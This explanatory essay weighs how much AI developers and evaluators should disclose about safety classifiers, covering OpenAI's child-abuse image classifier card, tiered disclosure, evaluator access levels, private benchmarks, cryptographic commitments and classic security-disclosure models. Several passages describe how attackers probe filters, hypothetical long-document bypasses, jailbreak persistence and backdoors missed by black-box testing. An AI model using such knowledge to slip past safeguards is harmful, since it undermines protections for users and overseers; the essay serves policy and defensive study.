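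The point about neglect depended on how little developers were investing in agents in 2023, and the point about supervision holds only if the steps people read reflect what the system is doing. The value of early warning depends on neither condition, and it applies to the hypothetical chatbot. Publishing that the chatbot answers 70 of 100 dangerous questions might interest competitors, but regulators would learn that they have something to prepare for. Christiano's argument doesn't support publishing a filter's threshold, because nobody needs the threshold to see how capable a model is.

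### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material in images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free online-safety tools and had connected one of them to the classifier for the launch, so it isn't a neutral source.

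Platforms have long compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This method can't identify new images, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate whether an image shows abuse. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, counted fewer than five such classifiers on the market. They found that an engineer choosing among them usually couldn't learn whether the maker had trained the classifier on confirmed abuse images or had combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. Nor could the engineer learn how often the classifier failed. As a result, platforms set thresholds badly, assigned human reviewers to the wrong material, or gave up on the tools.

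Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag about 520, and reviewers would have about 480 fewer harmless images to check.

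Three companies tried the classifier early, but each measured something different, so their results can't be compared directly. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

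The most troubling figures concern race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% of those tagged as other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. OpenAI also disclosed weaker results for images of the youngest children.

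Before OpenAI improves the classifier, a platform can respond to these figures by lowering the threshold, sending more borderline images to human reviewers, or adding a second tool. It can also plan how many reviewers it needs, but to do so it has to understand why a classifier's accuracy on a test set may not carry over to its own traffic. ROOST notes that the card explains this.

Because abusive images are rare, a classifier's flags can be much less accurate on a platform than in a test set. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 900 abusive images and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform with 100 abusive images among a million, it flags 90 abusive images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% are correct. A platform that had seen only the test-set figure would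 hire far too few people to review the flags.

The card has important limitations. OpenAI hadn't tested the classifier on video. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that US racial categories don't measure skin tone, and they expect OpenAI to investigate what causes the racial gap. Other makers publish no comparable cards, so a platform can't tell whether their products have the same gap or a worse one. Few outsiders can check the figures, because possessing the test images is a crime in most places. François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keep a secure test set and run every maker's classifier against it. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests.

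François and colleagues blame the earlier silence partly on a fear of going first, since a company that publishes its failures looks worse than competitors that publish nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier article, praise OpenAI for publishing anyway. The response of other AI companies will show how much influence one company's example has without a legal requirement.

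### Whether a safety classifier has a key

Supporters of withholding can reply to the argument from cryptography that a cipher is safe to publish because its key stays secret. Someone who knows the method but lacks the key still faces more possible keys than any computer could try. A safety classifier has no obvious equivalent to the key. It applies the same learned patterns to everyone, and a person who understands them well enough can word a request so that it passes.

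The classifier's weights are the closest equivalent to a cipher's key. A developer can keep them secret and retrain the classifier if they leak, although retraining takes much more work than choosing a new key. But an attacker can do without the weights, because a chatbot user learns a little about the classifier from each request it blocks or allows. With a good cipher, an enemy can intercept any number of messages and learn practically nothing about the key. A threshold is even harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is a single number that an attacker may be able to estimate.

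A company could instead publish its classifier and keep its written rules private. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable classifier, allows this because it takes its rules as input each time someone uses it. OpenAI has published accuracy tests for it, along with sample rules for protecting teenagers that the company says don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. This resembles the arrangement Kerckhoffs wanted, with a public system and a private part that the owner can replace. However, cryptographers choose keys at random, while a rule against chemical weapons has to describe chemical weapons, so an attacker can guess much of it. Honest users also have good reason to want to read the rules.

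The reply is therefore right that a classifier has no secret that, if kept, would make everything else safe to publish. But hiding the design may not be a good substitute. If attackers can learn about a filter by using it, secrecy mainly slows them down.

A developer can also limit how often someone can try to get past a safeguard. A four-digit bank card PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but the card is reasonably safe because the bank blocks it after a few wrong guesses. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI now responds to attempts to find child abuse material in ChatGPT by deleting the conversation and pausing the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI announced these measures publicly, and they don't depend on secrecy. They work less well against someone who can keep opening new accounts.

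The reply also applies to some kinds of information much more than others. The lack of a key is a strong reason to keep the hypothetical chatbot's weakness with long documents secret until the company has fixed it, but a weak reason to withhold the score of 2 in 100, because the score doesn't reveal which two questions the chatbot answered.

OpenAI's figure for images tagged as Black is a harder case because, although it is an error rate, an offender can also learn from it which images the classifier is more likely to miss. François and colleagues answer such worries by arguing that adversaries find weaknesses for themselves, and they recommend several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. Their first point is weaker here than for a chatbot, because only approved organisations can run the classifier, and an offender who tested it by uploading images to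 a platform would risk a report to the authorities. The stronger argument for publishing the figure is that platforms can compensate for the gap immediately. Before November 2026, they had no figure to act on.

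## The case for telling different audiences different amounts

Anyone can read the model card for OpenAI's classifier for abuse images, but only approved organisations can run the classifier. Tiered disclosure extends this approach to everything a developer or outside tester knows about a model. The public gets a general account, vetted outsiders get more detail, and whoever can fix a flaw gets all the details. Supporters of tiers agree with those who favour withholding that attackers can read anything published, but they also agree with those who favour publication that someone outside the company has to check its claims.

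For example, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The public learned that newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses, and that both companies would move their own systems to them by mid-2027. Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that the companies won't publish their methods. A bank can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works, but it can't check the companies' statement that there is no immediate threat.

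### Three audiences and three things to withhold

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* applies tiers of disclosure to AI model testing. The guidance's default is openness, so evaluators should publish what they were trying to measure, how they measured it, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest.

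Much of this information is no use to attackers. For example, the company can publish a confidence interval for its test results without revealing any of the questions. In the guidance's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions is 74% to 89%. The hypothetical chatbot, with its safeguards on, gave useful answers to 2 of 100 dangerous questions, and a similar calculation gives a range of about 1% to 7%.

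The guidance recommends withholding three kinds of material:

- **Dangerous datasets.** Some tests need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Evaluators should share these only with vetted recipients who need them. They should tell everyone else how they built and validated the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples.
- **Adversarial findings.** Publishing everything learned from jailbreak tests would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook".
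- **Test sets that could leak into training.** If developers train a later model on published questions, its score no longer predicts how it will handle new ones.

How much an evaluator shares also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results. Trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix the problems. If an outside evaluator found that the hypothetical chatbot's filter misses requests inside long documents, it could send the company the prompts that worked and brief a government institute on the flaw. It could then publish the overall scores and a general description of its tests.

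*Blueprints of Trust* sums up a similar approach to system cards as "open design and closed exploit details". Under this rule, developers publish how the system works, how they tested it and what broad hazards it poses, but withhold the details an attacker would need. The argument for openness, familiar from open-source software, is that more readers find more flaws.

The paper illustrates the rule with an imaginary health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company strengthens a filter, adds an instruction to the chatbot, and then updates its public card. The card gives the flaw a tracking number, describes it as a bypass through "social/pop-culture framing", and lists the safeguards that changed. The company keeps the full incident report internal.

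It can be hard to describe a safeguard's design without revealing how to exploit it, though. If the hypothetical chatbot's filter read only the first ten pages of a document, explaining this would also reveal where an attacker could put the request.

Other proposals divide information similarly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies publish summaries of how they govern the models their own staff use, and give details such as who can access those models to regulators and trusted third parties. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks from AI. Participants supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed attack scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that the structure of a risk estimate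 is often more useful to others than the numbers in it, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

The level of detail in the public tier can also vary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four options for what the public could learn about an outside review of a developer: nothing, only that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A summary would cover the review's scope, main findings and limitations, and the evaluators' access. The agreement could also let the developer block publication of the findings, provided the developer still disclosed the review's purpose and dates. Readers would still know that a review had taken place and could ask why no findings had appeared.

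### Limiting claims that outsiders can't check

A company could misuse tiers by making a strong safety claim in public and restricting all the evidence to a tier that almost nobody can see. To prevent this, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, be limited to weaker claims when outsiders can check less of the evidence.

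Authors who publish their prompts, code and scoring rules can make their claims at full strength. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel examines the evidence and states publicly whether it is adequate. The authors can then make a strong but qualified claim. If even the panel can't see the evidence, the authors may mention the result as context but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

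Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an invented paper that makes three claims. The first is that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. The second is that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts, so those prompts go to the panel. The third is that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents, which counts only as context. Under the same rule, if the hypothetical chatbot company refused to show anyone its 100 dangerous questions, it could say it had run the test but couldn't cite the result as grounds for release.

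The proposal responds to what Vishwarupe and colleagues call an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers some evidence for this in a small pilot study, where none of the ten papers examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is too small to measure how common such checks are, but it suggests they are not routine.

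A conference can't impose this rule on a system card, which a company publishes itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to submit important work anyway, because peer review gives it a credibility that corporate reports lack. That may be true of research papers, but peer review gives a company little reason to weaken the wording of a launch announcement.

### What evaluators can conclude at each level of access

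Vetted evaluators also differ in how much they see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer might tell these evaluators about its safeguards into three levels.

| Level of information | What the developer provides | What the evaluator can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of safeguards, the types of incident it tracks, and known vulnerabilities | The developer's general approach |
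| Substantial | Error rates, filter thresholds, and the design of filters and refusal rules | Where coverage has gaps, and whether monitoring is robust enough |
| Comprehensive | The classifiers themselves, the data used to train refusals (including attack prompts), and rules on staff access | Whether the safeguards hold up in tests aimed at their weak points |

With minimal information, an evaluator of the hypothetical chatbot would learn that it has a chemistry filter and a weaker fallback model. With substantial information, the evaluator would know that the filter's blocking threshold is 0.6 and could test whether requests scoring just below it are harmless. With comprehensive information, the evaluator could run the filter separately from the chatbot and search it for weaknesses such as the one with long documents.

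Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, which combine this information with access to the model and time to test it. At Access Level 1, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, including from versions without safeguards. They will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities and can offer only basic assurance. At Access Level 2, they can also train the model further on their own data and see how the classifiers respond, which lets them test the safeguards more realistically. At Access Level 3, they can also examine the model's internal workings and read full internal test reports, so they can check the company's own results.

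The access levels don't match the table exactly. Level 1 already includes error rates and filter designs, because Charnock and colleagues think evaluators need them to judge safeguards as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Filter thresholds come only at Level 3, although the table places them under substantial information. So even a detailed scheme for sharing information with vetted outsiders doesn't settle how sensitive thresholds are.

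Extra information helps only if evaluators have time to use it. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. Documents also can't replace access to the model itself. An evaluator who has the full training data but can only send requests to the model may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

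OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared information at Level 2, giving the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards' architecture, documented vulnerabilities and classifier scores. Charnock and colleagues think all the leading companies could provide Level 2 access, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with the white-box access of Level 3.

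### Private questions, public design

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. It is contaminated when its questions get into a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. In one informal test, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hybrid benchmarks. Benchmark makers would keep a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and publish its design (what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so).

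The maker of the SAT, an American university entrance test, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, NIST tests face recognition software on images that vendors never see, then publishes its methods and an analysis of the errors, including differences between demographic groups.

Publishing a test to everyone and keeping it private both have drawbacks. Stanford publishes nearly all of its HELM benchmark, so anyone can check it, but developers can also train on it. The data company Scale AI keeps the questions in its SEAL tests private, but it also supplies training data to model developers. That data may resemble the test questions, and outsiders can't check because they can't see the questions.

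Supporters of hybrid benchmarks disagree about whether scoring rules count as content. Truong and colleagues would hide them, because developers can aim at a known formula. Their example is Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Its questions change constantly but its ranking formula is public, and Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model there and published only the best result. The Canadian guidance says evaluators should explain how they calculate a score, since readers otherwise can't interpret it. For safety tests, the Canadian position seems stronger, because hiding the questions already makes it harder to train for the test, and a reader who doesn't know what counts as a "useful" answer can't tell what a result of 2 in 100 means.

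Private test questions also complicate tiered disclosure. The developer can usually be given the most detail safely, but here it is the party most likely to misuse the information. An evaluator testing a hosted model has to send each question to the developer's servers, where the company could record it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept a fully private set in reserve.

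In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say a privacy problem exists when either the model's owner or the evaluator wants to withhold information that the other needs. If this is true in both directions, the problem is mutual. The hypothetical company wants to protect its filter, which the evaluator needs to examine. The evaluator wants to protect its questions, which the company may ask to see to check that the evaluator is following the agreed rules.

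A neutral intermediary could solve this by seeing everything and telling each side only what it needs to know. This arrangement requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Technical methods are meant to reduce how much trust is needed.

### Checking information without revealing it

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is inside. The processor can also sign a statement of what it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a government agency that uses AI to assess grant applications could use one:

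1. The agency publishes digital fingerprints of the approved model, scoring guide, instructions and software.
2. Before an assessment starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of what the agency has actually loaded, and signs it with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer.
3. An independent verifier compares the two.

If they match, applicants know that the agency used the approved model, though they never see it. They still have to trust the manufacturer, and the match doesn't show that the scoring guide is fair.

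In a safety test, the developer could load its model into an enclave, the evaluator could load its questions, and only the scores would come out. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The hypothetical company could use one to prove that its filter produced the published results on an agreed set of requests, without handing over the filter. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, the main proposals for such audits protect the company's model while assuming that the developer can see the whole audit, including the evaluator's questions. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably also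 need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models.

A valid proof about one model may not apply to the model customers actually use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and could then switch to a different model. To prevent this, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the audited model, a kind of sealed record. It then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show customers that their answers came from that model. The company has to make the commitment before it sees the audit data, because otherwise it can adjust the model to pass.

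### A commitment, step by step

A cryptographic commitment can cover a document as well as a model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to show different contents.

A simple way to make one is with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "hello world" into one beginning b94d27b9. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different files that give the same string.

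Suppose the hypothetical company writes a report on the flaw with long documents and decides to withhold it.

1. The company adds a long random number to the finished report. Without this, outsiders could guess short or predictable contents, hash each guess and look for a match. If the file contained only the filter's threshold, they would find it within a few tries.
2. The company hashes the file and publishes the resulting string in its system card, with a timestamp from an independent service.
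3. A year later, an auditor asks for the report, and the company hands over the file with the random number.
4. The auditor hashes the file and compares the result with the string in the system card. Changing even a comma would produce a different string.
5. If the company eventually publishes the file, anyone can repeat the check.

Until the last step, the public has to take the auditor's word for it, because only someone with the file can compute its hash. Even before then, the commitment keeps the company from quietly rewriting the report after an accident, or showing two auditors different versions without one of them noticing.

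A matching hash proves that the report hasn't changed since the company published the hash, but not that the report was true when it was written. The report may leave out the worst results, or the company may have written a second one that it never hashed. The company could also publish the hashes of two reports with opposite conclusions and later reveal only the convenient one, unless it had to state in advance what each hash covered. The hash also doesn't show that the company had a good reason to withhold the report, and it doesn't oblige the company to hand the report over.

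*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends a similar procedure for disputes over who owns a model, using a random number, an independent timestamp and an auditor. It cautions that the procedure does not cryptographically prove authorship, and that the auditor should also look at training records, licences and other documents. An auditor of a safety report would likewise need the test records to judge the report's accuracy.

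More than 99% of the software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found were still unpatched when the company announced the model in April 2026. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic provided cryptographic commitments as part of its disclosure process. This method suits software flaws better than safety reports, because once the software's maker has patched a flaw, Anthropic can open the commitment and other people can test whether the flaw was real.

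Commitments could also protect test questions. A planned feature of *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a standard for testing AI agents, would seal the expected answers so that the agent's developers can't read them but the testing software can check the agent's answers against them.

### Leaks, workload and exclusion

Every additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a document each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with five recipients and 40% with fifty. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with access to safety classifiers learn ways to get past them, and that these methods would help attackers if leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks with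 supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire, and logs of who opened which file. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk with such measures.

These precautions take staff time, and the people who know how to set them up may be busy elsewhere. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would have five to seven members and review at most five papers per conference cycle during its pilot. NeurIPS doesn't have the secure systems or legal agreements to host these reviews, so the panel would rely on national AI institutes and other outside bodies. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also said that someone who discloses a risk before a fix exists may be sued, and may therefore prefer to say nothing unless the law offers protection.

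Tiers also exclude people. Anthropic decided Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and restricted it to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). A small software company outside that group couldn't use the model to check its own code. The Canadian guidance gives governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies as examples of trusted actors, but doesn't set out how to choose them. A journalist, or a researcher with no official role, would usually get only the public tier.

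In practice, the developer often chooses the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations have depended on voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse to work with an evaluator whose terms it dislikes. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press too hard. Vishwarupe and colleagues also worry about independence, because few people are qualified to review this work and some have ties to the companies. They would bar panel members from reviewing anyone they had worked with in the previous five years, which would shrink the pool further.

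Independent checks are already scarce for ordinary published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 test results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some of those differences may come from different test settings, but a reader with a single score can't tell whether another tester would have got a different one.

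## How much knowing about a safeguard helps an attacker

Deciding whether to withhold a detail, publish it or disclose it in tiers depends on estimating how much it would help an attacker, beyond what the attacker could have discovered anyway. Two models from the early 2000s describe what this gain depends on. Both concern software and physical defences, but their assumptions are specific enough to compare with an AI safeguard.

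### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire wrote that two sayings about secrecy were each often wrong: "no security through obscurity", which computer security experts say, and "loose lips sink ships", a slogan from the Second World War. He made this point in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the message announcing his model to a mailing list.

The model, set out in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. A disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Combining the two effects gives four cases, shown here with examples from the hypothetical chatbot with a chemistry filter.

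| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | How the company tests its filter, which other developers can copy or correct |
| High | Low | Military | The filter's weakness with long documents, before the company has repaired it |
| High | High | Information sharing | The same weakness, if rival companies' filters have it too |
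| Low | Low | Public domain | The fact that the chatbot refuses to help with chemical weapons |

Swire then asks why secrecy seems to work better for armies than for programmers. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall into it the first time, but after that the trespasser's friends know where it is and walk around it. Secrecy is therefore most useful against a first attack. It loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another.

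All three conditions are common in computing. An attacker loses almost nothing by testing a firewall, unlike an army that storms a walled city. When Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. He compared hackers to video game players, who post online how to get past a difficult level. A chatbot is at least as easy to test as a firewall, because anyone with an account can type a question and see whether it answers.

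A defender can restore some of the value of secrecy by changing its defences unpredictably, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned before. Swire suggested shipping software in many slightly different versions for this reason. But frequent changes also inconvenience legitimate users, and Swire gave the example of having to replace his government password every 90 days. If a company retrained its chemistry filter every week, it would frustrate some attackers, but a teacher might find that the filter blocked a request it had allowed the week before.

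Swire thought defenders had good reason to keep surveillance methods secret, even where they could be open about firewalls and packaged software. His reason was that an attacker who falls into a pit discovers it, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

A hosted chatbot has features of both the military and the open-source case. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves, nobody can warn them without also alerting attackers, and no central authority can install a fix. The developer of a hosted chatbot can install a fix for everyone, so announcing a flaw to the public helps defenders less. But attackers can easily test the chatbot, so what it blocks doesn't stay secret for long.

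The model depends on knowing how much attackers learn from each attempt, which Swire called L. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought L was harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and warned that defenders who underestimate it will wrongly assume that attackers need weeks to work something out. Shostack added that attackers need only enough information to get started, and that outsiders can't easily tell how well the underground trade in such information works. In reply, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate.

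### Anderson's argument that openness can help both sides equally

Shevlane and Dafoe, like Swire, weigh how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argued that in a large, complex system, making flaws easier for everyone to find, such as by publishing a program's source code, would help attackers and defenders equally in the long run.

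The argument starts from how testing improves software. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. After ten minutes, testers might find a bug that causes a failure about every ten minutes, and after half an hour, one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test reveals a failure is roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Making a program run for 10,000 hours between failures takes about 10,000 hours of testing.

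Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug seven times harder to find. If the defenders had the code and the attackers didn't, the attackers would succeed only a seventh as often. But if the defenders also worked without the code, their 10,000 hours of testing would remove only as many bugs as about 1,430 hours would have removed with it. The attackers would then face more remaining bugs, each seven times harder to find. These two effects cancel out, so an attacker would still need about 10,000 hours to find a way in.

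By the same arithmetic, an attacker who obtained a program's leaked source code would need only about 1,430 hours if the defenders had tested the program without that code.

In practice, companies test with inside knowledge before release. Anderson thought this advantage would soon fade, because a few dozen staff might test a product for a year before tens of thousands of outside volunteers began testing it without access to the code. The volunteers would soon find more bugs than the staff had, even if lacking the code made each bug 100 times harder to find. AI developers also have far more users than staff. However, the argument depends on outsiders reporting the flaws they find, and someone who has jailbroken a chatbot may prefer to keep using the jailbreak.

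Anderson's result applies to an ideal world, and he was more interested in what upsets the balance. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), he complained that people had read it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The original paper describes several departures from the ideal:

- **Slow repairs.** IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Another company spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame for a flaw.
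- **Uneven attention.** Volunteers fix the failures that annoy them, while a hostile government can concentrate on one neglected component.
- **Large numbers of rare bugs.** Imagine a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one of them and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug.

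Jailbreaks probably most resemble rare bugs, since attackers can reword a dangerous request in a vast number of ways. A developer can block thousands of these rewordings and still miss the one an attacker tries. Anderson's calculation also assumes that repairs remove bugs permanently, which may not be true when a developer retrains a classifier.

### A race to find the same flaw

A hypothetical race illustrates both models. Attackers and defenders search independently for the same flaw. Attackers find such flaws at an average rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. If both rates stay constant, the probability that the attackers find the flaw first is *a/(a + d)*.

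With *a* = 1 and *d* = 3, the attackers win 25% of the time. If publishing the filter's design doubles both rates, they still win 25% of the time, as expected from Anderson's argument. However, someone finds the flaw in six weeks on average instead of three months. If publication quadruples the attackers' rate and doubles the defenders', the attackers' chance of winning rises to 40%. If it doubles the attackers' rate and quadruples the defenders', the attackers' chance falls to about 14%.

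So far we have assumed that defenders repair the flaw as soon as they find it. The next table also shows what happens if a repair takes a month, and if no repair is possible.

| Effect of publication | Attackers find the flaw before an immediate repair | Attackers find it before a repair that takes one month | Attackers find an unfixable flaw within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 1, *d* = 3) | 25% | 31% | 63% |
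| Doubles both rates (*a* = 2, *d* = 6) | 25% | 37% | 86% |
| Helps attackers more (*a* = 4, *d* = 6) | 40% | 57% | 98% |
| Helps defenders more (*a* = 2, *d* = 12) | 14% | 27% | 86% |

The final column depends only on the attackers' rate, *a*, because defenders gain nothing by finding a flaw they can't fix. The risk in that column is 1 − *e*^(−*a*), where *e* is about 2.718. Publication raises it from 63% to 86%, even if it helps defenders twice as much as attackers. If a repair takes one month, the same publication lowers the risk only slightly, from 31% to 27%.

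Swire anticipated this result. He wrote that if defenders have patched everything they can and a flaw remains, openness lets more attackers learn about it without leading to any improvement. His example was the periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent, so codemakers had more reason to hide how their systems worked.

An individual jailbreak usually belongs in the middle column. Anthropic, for example, needed up to three weeks to block the technique that Amazon's researchers reported in June 2026. Models' general vulnerability to jailbreaks is closer to the final column, because nobody has a complete fix for it.

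Publishing information about a safeguard can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but only flaws the defenders don't already know about. If a company already knows that its filter struggles with long documents, publishing that weakness speeds up attackers and doesn't help the company find it. The case for publishing a safeguard's general design is therefore stronger than the case for publishing an unrepaired flaw.

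### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

The race also depends on how often attackers find flaws that nobody has disclosed. Rescorla argued in *Does anyone know of any studies on user adoption of security s/w* that attackers probably miss most of these flaws. Many flaws survive for years even though defenders work hard to find them, so defenders must have a small chance of finding any particular one. Attackers' chance must also be small unless they are much more capable than defenders.

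Attackers do find some flaws before the public does, and can keep them secret for a long time. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products for the first appearance of malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest had lasted about two and a half years. Nobody had previously identified 11 of the 18 flaws as exploited before disclosure.

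Secrecy didn't stop these attackers, but it probably limited their number. Before disclosure, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers each. Afterwards, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Some of the increase may come from repackaged copies of the same attack, though Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained all of it. Their method can't show how many undisclosed flaws attackers never found, so their findings don't refute Rescorla.

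*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. Using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, the study found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) added in an LSE business blog post, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, that the total number of attacks was about the same either way. Attacks began sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner.

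Ransbotham and Mitra think attackers gave up earlier because firms had put countermeasures in place earlier. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Even if the total number of attacks is the same, their timing matters. A firm that can respond within days may prefer an early warning, while a small firm with nobody to install updates may suffer more from the early attacks.

Patches can also reveal flaws, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on flaws that were secret, published but unpatched, or published with a patch. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, but when the patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. This problem should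 be smaller for a hosted chatbot, because the company repairs it on its own servers and attackers never receive a patch to examine.

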